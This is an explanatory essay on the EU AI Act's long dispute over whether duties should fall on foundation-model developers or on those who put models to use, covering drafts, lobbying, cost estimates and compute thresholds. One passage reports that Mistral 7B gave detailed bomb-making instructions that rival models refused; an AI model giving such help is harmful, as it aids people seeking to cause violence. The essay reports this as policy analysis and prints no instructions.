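# Regulating AI models or regulating their uses: the dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

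## How the law moved from uses to models, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's first draft based a company's duties on what its AI product was for, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have many duties and a company selling a spam filter almost none. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, did not fit this approach well because they can do many different tasks and other companies build them into their own products. Most texts from 2023 call them "foundation models". Governments, members of the European Parliament, companies and campaigners argued over whether the law should bind the companies that develop such models or only those that put them to a particular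 use, and the final Act places some duties on both.

### The value chain and the lawmakers

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. That company is the model provider, or upstream provider. A smaller firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it under its own name. This firm is a downstream provider, and its tool is an AI system, meaning a working product that contains one or more models, plus an interface and other parts. An employer, which the Act calls a deployer, then buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. Together, these firms form the value chain. The chain can also be shorter, because the model provider may sell its own chatbot, which is a general-purpose system, and an employer can paste CVs straight into it.

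Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Two bodies then amend it, and both must adopt it: the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit. Governments take six-month turns in the Council's presidency, and the country in the chair writes the compromise drafts. Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators and the Commission's meet in closed sessions called trilogues to settle a single text. (Most Council papers on the AI Act carry the same title, so the date and the presidency are the way to tell them apart.)

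### Intended purpose as the switch

The Commission based its approach on EU product-safety law, which already covers products such as machinery and medical devices. Under that law, one company, the provider, is responsible for the product. Before selling it, the provider checks that it meets the legal requirements, which is called conformity assessment. The provider then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the Union. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency's draft of 29 November, applies the same procedure to high-risk AI in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. One recital, important for what followed, makes the provider responsible for a high-risk system whether or not it designed or developed it.

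The Commission's 2021 proposal based a provider's obligations on the risk posed by how an AI system was used. Its recitals, which appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, traced possible harm to the "specific application and use" of AI. The Commission had taken this approach since its 2020 White Paper, which EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) describes as concerned with the risk from "certain uses of such technology". The proposal would ban a few practices outright, including social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For some other systems, such as those that converse with people or produce lifelike fake images, it would require that people be told. The remaining uses would face no new obligations.

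Whether a product counts as high-risk depends mostly on its "intended purpose". The draft defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The list of high-risk uses likewise covers systems "intended to be used" for particular tasks. The provider's own description therefore largely determines whether the high-risk duties apply. If a hiring-software firm advertises a tool for ranking applicants, its description matches an entry on the list, and the firm takes on duties covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

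The same test gives a different result for the model. Its provider describes something that answers questions, translates and writes text. This matches no entry on the list, so the high-risk duties do not apply. They apply only once the hiring-software firm states a purpose, and they all fall on that firm. It must vouch for the quality of training data it has never seen and document a development process that another company ran. The firm has little leverage to get help, because the draft deals with suppliers of pre-trained models in a recital, which is not binding on its own. Under that recital, suppliers "should cooperate, as appropriate". If the employer simply pastes CVs into a general chatbot, it is unclear whether the high-risk duties apply at all.

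Other definitions also depended on a system's intended purpose. "Performance" meant the system's ability to achieve that purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" meant predictable use outside it. Under these definitions, neither could be assessed for a model without an intended purpose.

### Which layer carries the duties: the drafts

In its progress report of 22 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the Council of the EU said that several member states thought the division of responsibilities might need to be reconsidered. Providers of AI systems would carry most of the obligations, but these states observed that the boundaries between companies in real value chains are often blurred.

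A week later Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed leaving general-purpose systems themselves out of the Act. Under its new Article 52a, selling or using such a system, open source or not, would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Slovenia also amended the definition of intended purpose so that general-purpose systems would have none. Anyone who gave such a system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with one, would count as the provider. In the hiring example, all the obligations would therefore fall on the hiring-software firm and none on the model provider. An employer who used a chatbot to screen applicants would also become a provider. Slovenia's reason was that the upstream company may have little or no influence over whether another company's product complies. That is true of the finished hiring tool, but the argument is weaker for the model's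 training data, which the hiring-software firm cannot influence.

France held the next presidency and reversed course. In the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, it struck out Article 52a and put Articles 4a to 4c in its place. The important device is a single line of Article 4b. For general-purpose systems, any mention of intended purpose was to mean *possible* use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The switch no longer waited for the provider to state a purpose. A company whose general-purpose system might end up in a hiring tool would have to:

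- meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, information for users, accuracy and cybersecurity;
- assess its own conformity and keep the paperwork for ten years;
- give downstream providers the information they need to comply.

Article 4a extended all this to pre-trained models, including those that customers would fine-tune (train further for their own needs).

Article 4b had two exceptions. The first was for providers that excluded every high-risk use in their instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith and was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The provider also had to act when it learned of statistically significant trends of misuse. The second exception was for small and medium-sized companies. It did not cover the ordinary high-risk duties, so a small hiring-software firm building on a small company's model would again have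 carried nearly all the duties alone. France, which wrote this draft, was among the governments resisting binding duties on models eighteen months later.

The Czech presidency softened the French text. In September 2022 it reworked Article 4b to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems, as the Council of the EU (2022) explained to delegations. On 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments adopted a common position, unanimously according to the Council's trilogue preparation note of November 2023. Article 4b still imposed duties in principle, but left their content to be settled later. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the high-risk rules would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would specify how they applied after an impact assessment and with regard to technical feasibility. It would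 do so in an implementing act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national governments.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council's text had covered general-purpose *systems* and still depended on a possible high-risk use, whereas Parliament's text regulated the model itself. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes Parliament's definition of such a model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output". Article 28b wrote duties for the providers of these models into the law, and the duties would apply before anyone had built a product on them. Companies that only use a foundation model fell outside Article 28b, as Sidley's *European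 Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* points out, but could still have high-risk duties of their own.

In November 2023 the trilogue came close to failing over foundation models, after France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper (an informal position paper) that favoured self-regulation for them. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, Genna (2024) recalls that the issue could have derailed the agreement right up to the end, since four governments may be enough to block a decision in the Council. He adds that the talks were hard to follow because Parliament and Council used different legal definitions, which made it difficult to measure how far apart they were.

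Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed a compromise in a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain argued that the Council and Parliament seemed to share "the same concerns and objectives" while their approaches "focus on different parts of the AI value chain". This reading was convenient for a mediator. It fits the texts of December 2022 and June 2023 well, but somewhat understates the dispute, because several governments did not want binding rules for models in any form. If the two positions concern different layers, a negotiator can combine them, and the Spanish proposal roughly did so. It gave every provider of a general-purpose model a limited set of duties, gave providers of models with "systemic risk" some more, and kept separate rules for general-purpose systems. A new AI Office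 inside the Commission would supervise models, and national market authorities would supervise systems.

The proposal needed a test for systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Spain suggested two thresholds. The first was for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^26 operations, the law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities". Under the second, the law would presume that a model had a significant effect on the market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider whose model met either threshold would have to notify the Commission, but could still argue that the model was an exception. A modest model that more than 10,000 small firms in the Union were registered to use would meet the second threshold without meeting the first.

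Eight days later, on 6 December, the draft *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25, and removed the business-user threshold from the classification rule. Spain had wanted every model provider to carry out model evaluation, but the draft required it only for models with systemic risk, along with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This made the basic tier's obligations lighter, while the lower compute threshold would put more models in the upper tier. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the law on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July.

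### What the Act provides

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations;
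- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers are exempt from the first two obligations if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, unless the model has systemic risk. None of the four obligations depends on the model's purpose. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

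The Act keeps 10^25 as the compute threshold for the upper tier. A model trained with more computation than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In the recitals, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the lawmakers accept that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only once it is on the market. They use compute as a rough stand-in because a company can estimate it before release. The verbal definition is less helpful, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Genna finds somewhat tautological.

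Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines these risks to include serious harm to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights that can spread along the value chain.

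The 2021 design remained in place alongside these changes. High-risk duties still apply to systems, and a system's intended purpose still determines whether they apply. The hiring-software firm is still the provider of a high-risk system and responsible for its conformity assessment, but it now has a legal right to information from the model provider.

The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out the rules between companies. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems, so an employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but must supply the necessary information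 and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The French draft of 2022 had a similar exemption but made it conditional on good faith, which Article 25 does not. Suppliers to a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and help they will give. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, has since reworded both rules and lists what the original provider's help must include.

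Articles 53 and 55 do not specify what counts as sufficient documentation or a proper evaluation. Until European standards exist, the Act relies on a code of practice for this. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all model providers. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and commits them to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's notice, in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the code as a "voluntary, practical tool". Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company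 that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them.

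## The case for regulating only uses

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint non-paper on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, less than three weeks before the last trilogue. The non-paper argues for regulating uses, but neither the three governments nor most of the companies on their side applied that principle in full.

### The non-paper point by point

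Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* starts from the premise that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments say the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems. Yet they also favour rules for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which a law that regulated only uses would leave largely alone until somebody used them to, say, rank job applicants. They ask negotiators to distinguish these systems clearly from the models underneath.

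The governments oppose "un-tested norms" for the models themselves. "In the meantime", they propose "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which could follow the principles the G7 countries were then drawing up. Without giving a reason, they also reject a two-tier regime, so the developer of a small model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

The mandatory part is the model card, a document that every developer would have to publish describing its model's capabilities and limits. The governments suggest that the card list the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public.

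No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period, and did not correct the breaches after others reported them, the EU could design sanctions following an impact assessment. Even those sanctions would concern only transparency, so a developer that honestly reported doing very little security testing would apparently not face them.

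In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objected that codes of conduct provide no clear way to detect and remedy breaches. It pointed out that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. The non-paper partly addresses detection through its reports and public notices, but offers little remedy. Still, the model card closely resembles the documentation that Article 53 now requires. The governments and Parliament disagreed more about penalties and safety testing than about whether developers should disclose anything.

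### What the companies asked for

The software industry had taken a purer position a year earlier. On 27 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, ten associations led by BSA, a business software trade group, asked the EU to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act altogether. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, damage open-source development, and slow the uptake of AI in Europe (BSA, 2022). They also called its inclusion a "fundamental departure" from the Act's structure, according to Tech Monitor. That was accurate, since the French draft had replaced a system's stated purpose with its possible purposes as the basis for regulation, but it does not show that the original structure was adequate.

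Google took a more accommodating position in its October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It still wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI only where somebody deploys it in a high-risk application. But it also proposed that the Commission work with industry and outside experts to draw up a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to use performance tests to determine which models belonged in it. It opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, and preferred to disclose its adversarial testing methods rather than the results.

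Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, came closest to arguing that only uses should be regulated. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", its chief executive Arthur Mensch wrote in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. Mistral had recently applied this principle publicly with its first model, Mistral 7B, which would give detailed instructions for making a bomb when its main competitors' models refused. "It was not a mistake", Mensch said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He considered the maker of the application responsible for safety and thought the model company should supply tools for restricting the model.

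The comparison with C is weak here because, unlike a model, a programming language does not provide instructions for building a bomb. Safety tools also help only if a firm wants to use them. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without going through an application maker.

Aleph Alpha, a model developer in Heidelberg, supported regulating models themselves, with further duties that depended on openness instead of size. With Lengoo and Nyonic, two other AI companies, it co-signed European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories rejected compute thresholds but accepted documentation and internal adversarial testing for every model. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would need regular testing by outsiders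 before release and independent audits afterwards. The German AI Association (2023), whose members include many firms that build on other companies' models, backed the three governments but also asked for a defined list of minimum duties on model developers.

The evidence that lobbying moved the governments is inconclusive. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a "sudden U-turn" under pressure from national AI companies, and reports that Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. The governments say their position was consistent, because they had welcomed the Commission's proposal "from the beginning" and it was always about applications. That account is hard to reconcile with the French draft of May 2022. The timing and the companies' interests are consistent with lobbying, but also with governments wanting national champions for their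 own reasons. The non-paper was also milder on closed models than the statement Aleph Alpha had publicly signed a month before, though the companies may have requested something different in private.

### The same model in different settings

The central argument for regulating uses is that a model's risks depend on what people do with it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, give the example of parents who have ChatGPT write a birthday party invitation for their daughter and send it after only a glance. Members of the European Parliament were then reportedly considering whether to class generative AI as high-risk unless a human reviewed its output. The three scholars saw no high risk in the invitation, although an employer might use the same model to rank job applicants.

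Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that rules for models themselves end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". (One of the four authors works at Microsoft Research.) A model may produce unsuitable content when it writes children's stories, invent facts or expose client confidences when it drafts legal documents, and introduce security holes when it writes code. In their view, a rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that make each use worrying, so the regulator is left with technical properties such as size.

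Some dangers, however, vary much less with the setting. If a model can help a novice produce a pathogen, it can do so through almost any interface. While arguing against thresholds based on user numbers, Google conceded that the risk comes from harmful capabilities already present in a model, and that the Act should remain open to risks not tied to a specific use. Wang and colleagues also allow rules aimed at the technology itself if regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They name bioweapons and loss of control over advanced AI as candidates.

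Supporters of regulating only uses would keep exceptions to that approach narrow and look at the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory, and governments can control access to both. This works better for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, where the attacker needs little beyond a computer.

### Foreseeing every use

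Hacker and colleagues directed their most detailed criticism at the Council's text of December 2022. They argued that the provider of a capable language model could not honestly claim the exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses, because it knows that somebody will probably use the model to summarise medical files or assess loan applications. It would then have to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every high-risk use on the Act's list, plan how to reduce each risk, and test the model's performance for each use. To them, this seemed to "border on the impossible". The right precautions often depend on a product that does not exist yet, and many of the products the provider would have to imagine will never be built.

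This argument is convincing against the Council's text, but much less so against duties that a provider can meet without predicting uses, such as recording how it trained the model or testing whether the model will write malware. Parliament's Article 28b fell between the two. It required providers to show that they had reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

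Wang and colleagues extend the objection to testing itself. Benchmarks often do not resemble the tasks people give a model in practice, and fine-tuning or different prompts can change its behaviour markedly. They therefore criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. This criticism is hard to reconcile with their own exception for catastrophic risk. To act before a dangerous model spreads, a regulator needs some way to find out that it is dangerous, and testing before release is the obvious way, even if it is imperfect.

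Hacker and colleagues argue for regulating applications, but they would still place some duties on the companies that build the models. They acknowledge that downstream firms may lack the information and money to meet every duty themselves. They therefore propose compelling model developers to cooperate with these firms, with protection for trade secrets borrowed from American court procedure. They would also apply anti-discrimination law to developers, since bias can enter through the training data.

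### Who can afford to comply

If compliance costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, it hurts small companies most. Hacker and colleagues expected that only firms such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could afford to comply with the Council's text, and that the market would become more concentrated as a result. For European governments this was a strong argument, since most of the largest developers were American.

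In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), digital industry associations cited Commission data to warn that one AI product could cost a firm with 50 employees "well over €300,000". The number appears to come from a study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two partners. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written to correct an earlier misuse of the study, put the cost of an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Only providers of high-risk systems need one, and a firm that already has such a system pays less. The cost therefore comes from regulating uses and would remain even if the law exempted models completely.

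There is one estimate for models with a published method, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, priced Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text on the table. It assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), about €101,000 for outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Larger models would need longer evaluation. Adding up its components gives the following:

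| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The burden looks small, but the table supports the claim that it falls unevenly, with a share about nineteen times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The share would be higher still for a lean start-up, because The Future Society assumed a yearly payroll of €41 million for every developer, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. With a payroll of €5 million, the same compliance cost at 10^24 comes to about 3.4%. The Future Society also assumed that developers buy chips rather than rent them, which raises the investment and lowers the percentage, and it left out data governance and copyright duties. It called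 its calculations back-of-the-envelope.

Even so, €0.82 million is less than 1% of the €105 million that Mistral raised within weeks of its launch. On these numbers, Article 28b would have been a nuisance for a well-funded European developer and perhaps a serious obstacle for a university group or a small open-source project. The adopted Act requires much less of models below its compute threshold than Article 28b would have, so the cost argument against it is weaker.

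### Compute as a measure of danger

Google asked lawmakers to imagine two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data for bias and tests the model continuously, while the other does neither. A compute threshold treats the two models alike. It also misses models trained on a larger model's outputs and small models that perform unexpectedly well, such as Google's example, Mistral 7B. Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories went further and denied any correlation between compute and capability. That is an overstatement, as even Google accepted that larger models tend to be more capable when their design, training method and data are the same.

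Wang and colleagues add that rules tied to a technique encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky as genetically modified ones, or riskier.

Wang and colleagues recognise that compute has the advantage of being easy for a regulator to measure. Google preferred to use a set of performance tests instead, like crash tests for cars, but admitted that such tests were still "very nascent".

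The weakness of compute as a measure can support either leaving models alone or imposing duties on *all* of them. Philipp Hacker, lead author of the 2023 paper on ChatGPT, drew the second conclusion. Two days after the December deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model that rivalled GPT-3.5. Hacker took this as evidence that smaller models also need binding safety rules in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). He argued that correcting an error once in the model is cheaper than correcting it in a thousand products, and that self-regulation is "both inefficient and dangerous". He relied on The Future Society's estimate for the cost. He also called for adversarial testing of every foundation model and a threshold of 10^24 instead of 10^25 in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023).

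This is a change from the earlier paper, which put applications first. It leaves intact the objection to making providers analyse every conceivable use, a duty Hacker did not try to revive. He wrote both later pieces alone, so they do not show whether Engel and Mauer changed their minds.

### Positions since the deal

Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the two European companies at the centre of the dispute, have since accepted much of the law. In January 2024 Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called it "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", though he still expected hefty compliance costs (Clark, 2024). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but told an interviewer in March 2025 that it was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). Four months later Mistral joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and others in asking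 for a two-year pause (MLex, 2025). Mistral once said that nothing in the behaviour of models justified rules on them, but in a 2026 white paper it asks the EU to clarify the documentation requirements and define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models.

France and Germany signed an agreement at the Franco-German Council of Ministers in July 2026 to cooperate on AI safety through public institutes. France's institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, and Germany's new AI safety institute, DE-AISI, will work together and with the two countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* (2026). The agreement suggests that both governments see AI safety as a serious task for the state. It is compatible with either view of who should carry the legal duties, so it does not by itself mean that they have withdrawn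 their 2023 position. Italy, which wrote the non-paper with them, is not a party to the agreement.

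## The case for duties on model providers

Parliament's Article 28b placed duties on the developer of every foundation model. Its purpose, like that of the Council's Article 4b, was to distribute responsibilities in the value chain "more fairly", in the Council's words.

### What Article 28b required

The full text appears in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). The duties applied before a model reached the market, and open-source models had no exemption. The provider had to:

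- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and document those it could not remove;
- use only datasets whose sources it had examined for suitability and bias;
- design the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and test it extensively;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let downstream providers meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
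- run a quality management system;
- make the model's energy use measurable, and reduce it once standards for doing so existed;
- register the model in an EU database.

In the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, an April draft, the register entry would include data sources, computing power, training time, known risks, benchmark results and the results of internal and external tests. This is considerably more information than the model cards in the three governments' non-paper would contain.

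Providers of generative models also had to make clear that an AI system was involved, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Parliament supported these duties because firms further down the chain depend on a model they did not build. The April draft refers to the "downstream operator's lack of control" over development and the resulting "power imbalance". The adopted recital makes the same point, replacing "operator" with "AI provider", and adds that the duties do not turn foundation models into high-risk systems.

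Parliament also softened the April draft. The draft had required independent experts to take part in testing, but the adopted text mentions their involvement only as one suitable method. The draft would also have made model providers collect identity documents from their business customers and run spot checks on how those customers used the model. Parliament dropped both requirements, so Article 28b left the policing of uses mostly to others.

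### Information, repair and spread

Supporters of duties on model providers often don't distinguish between three claims, each of which supports a different kind of duty. They argue that only the provider has the necessary information, that only the provider can repair certain faults, and that a fault in a model is passed on to every product built on it.

The claim that providers have information their customers lack is the easiest to defend. Many firms use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, so they see only its inputs and outputs. Engler and Renda (2022) argue in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that such firms can rarely probe the model effectively, and that paying by the amount of data discourages them from testing at length. A firm that obtains the model itself can examine it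 more thoroughly, but still does not get the training data. The provider lacks information too, since it does not know which jobs a hiring tool will cover or how recruiters will use the tool's rankings. Missing information justifies a duty to disclose, but Article 28b would have required much more.

Disclosure is not enough when only the provider can repair a fault, because the downstream firm learns of the fault but cannot fix it. The Future of Life Institute argued that data governance and tests of cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability cannot happen "at the system level alone". It also claimed that biased training data increases discriminatory output "irrespective of what product developers do". This is an overstatement, because a hiring-software firm can remove names and photographs from CVs before the model reads them, or choose another model. But the firm usually cannot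 retrain the model from scratch, so it will be unable to remove some of the bias.

*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) warned that biases and privacy violations in a model would "trickle down into a myriad of possible future applications". A job applicant whom the model undervalues could be underrated by many employers, even if each bought its hiring tool from a different firm, and none of those firms would see the whole pattern. But the harm grows with the number of products that use the model, so this is a better reason for regulating popular models than obscure ones, and Article 28b treated them alike.

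### A hiring tool on a bought model

A small firm that builds hiring software on a model it reaches through an API carries the high-risk duties as the tool's provider. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, argued in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that such a firm might find it impossible to comply with the duties on data, documentation, accuracy, robustness, and risk and quality management. The firm's position varies considerably between these duties.

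**Data governance.** The firm can check its own data, such as the past CVs and hiring decisions it uses to adjust the tool, but it cannot vouch for the model's training data without the model provider's help.

The firm can measure the tool's accuracy alone, and is better placed to do so than the model provider, because it knows which jobs the tool is for and can compare the tool's rankings with those of experienced recruiters. Improving a poor result is harder. The firm can rewrite its instructions to the model, fine-tune the model if the provider offers that, or switch to another one.

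The firm can test for robustness by checking whether a ranking changes when an applicant only rewords a CV. The worry is realistic, since Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite a study in which redundant wording alone made models' output significantly worse. Fixing the problem is largely up to the model provider, which may also change the model after the firm has finished its tests. Parliament's recitals would have had the provider cooperate with the firm for as long as it offered the API, unless it handed over the model with extensive information or restricted the service so that the firm could comply without help.

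**Documentation.** The firm can describe its own instructions, interface and tests. It cannot describe how another company designed and trained the model.

Human oversight is the duty the firm can come closest to meeting alone. The firm designs the screen where a recruiter sees the ranking and can overrule it, and the employer supplies a competent recruiter. The firm needs little more from the model provider than a warning about known weaknesses.

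The SME Alliance was therefore right about data and documentation, but its argument is weaker for accuracy. It is also unclear how much upstream duties would have helped. Engler and Renda thought that even the French draft of May 2022 was unlikely to produce information specific enough for high-risk products built through an API. They also thought that a model's own conformity assessment would not guarantee that a product built on the model complied, and might not even help it comply.

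### One upstream test or many downstream tests

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 firms build products on the same model, and a full bias test costs each of them €50,000. Some of the work, such as checking whether the model associates certain names with lower competence, is the same for every product, while the rest depends on the product. If the model provider does the common work once and shares the results, each firm pays only for the work specific to its product.

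| Common part of the €50,000 test | All 200 firms test everything | Provider tests the common part once | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €10.0 million | €2.0 million | €8.0 million |
| €5,000 | €10.0 million | €9.0 million | €1.0 million |
| €0 | €10.0 million | €10.0 million | none |

The saving is the cost of the common part multiplied by 199, the number of repetitions avoided. There is no saving when the risk depends entirely on the use. Nor is there any if the provider keeps its results to itself, because the firms must then repeat the work and the provider's test is an extra expense. The provider's test could cost far more than a single firm's and still be worthwhile. In the top row, it would break even at €8 million.

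Bias in hiring probably falls in the middle. A general test may show that a model treats names differently, but whether this changes a ranking of nurses depends on the firm's instructions and criteria. Hacker and Holweg describe failures that a general test would miss, such as when a chatbot that judges eligibility for car insurance picks up bias from the insurer's own records. They propose that the model provider test the unmodified model against standard benchmarks, and that whoever adapts it test the result in its intended setting.

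### Who wanted duties on models

Helberger and Diakopoulos, scholars of information law and communication, wrote in February 2023, when the Council's Article 4b was the main proposal. They feared that the high-risk duties might apply only once somebody used a model in a high-risk area, which they considered too late. They also thought that classing every generative system as high-risk could lead to over-regulation. They therefore proposed a "general-risk category" with its own rules, and regular monitoring of very large models, similar to what EU law already required of very large online platforms.

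They also thought that the exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses left incentives for safety "potentially close to zero", but Hacker, Engel and Mauer doubted that the provider of a capable model could honestly claim the exemption. Who was right depends on how strictly authorities would have enforced its good-faith condition, which nobody could know in advance.

The Future of Life Institute was concerned with dangerous capabilities as well as costs. It rejected the comparison of a model with a hammer because few other products can give people instructions for causing harm. The same reason weakens Mensch's comparison with the programming language C. The institute argued that restrictions on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage even when the technology reaches the wrong hands. It wanted compulsory testing of models by both their developers and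 outsiders.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was mainly concerned about the cost to its members, and its position had narrowed by December 2023. *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models. It proposed duties only for dominant providers, including an assessment by an outside body, and suggested identifying these providers by computing power, end users and business users. This approach fits the argument about spread and reflects the bargaining power of large suppliers. It doesn't fit the argument about information well, because a firm that builds on a small company's model knows just as little about the training data.

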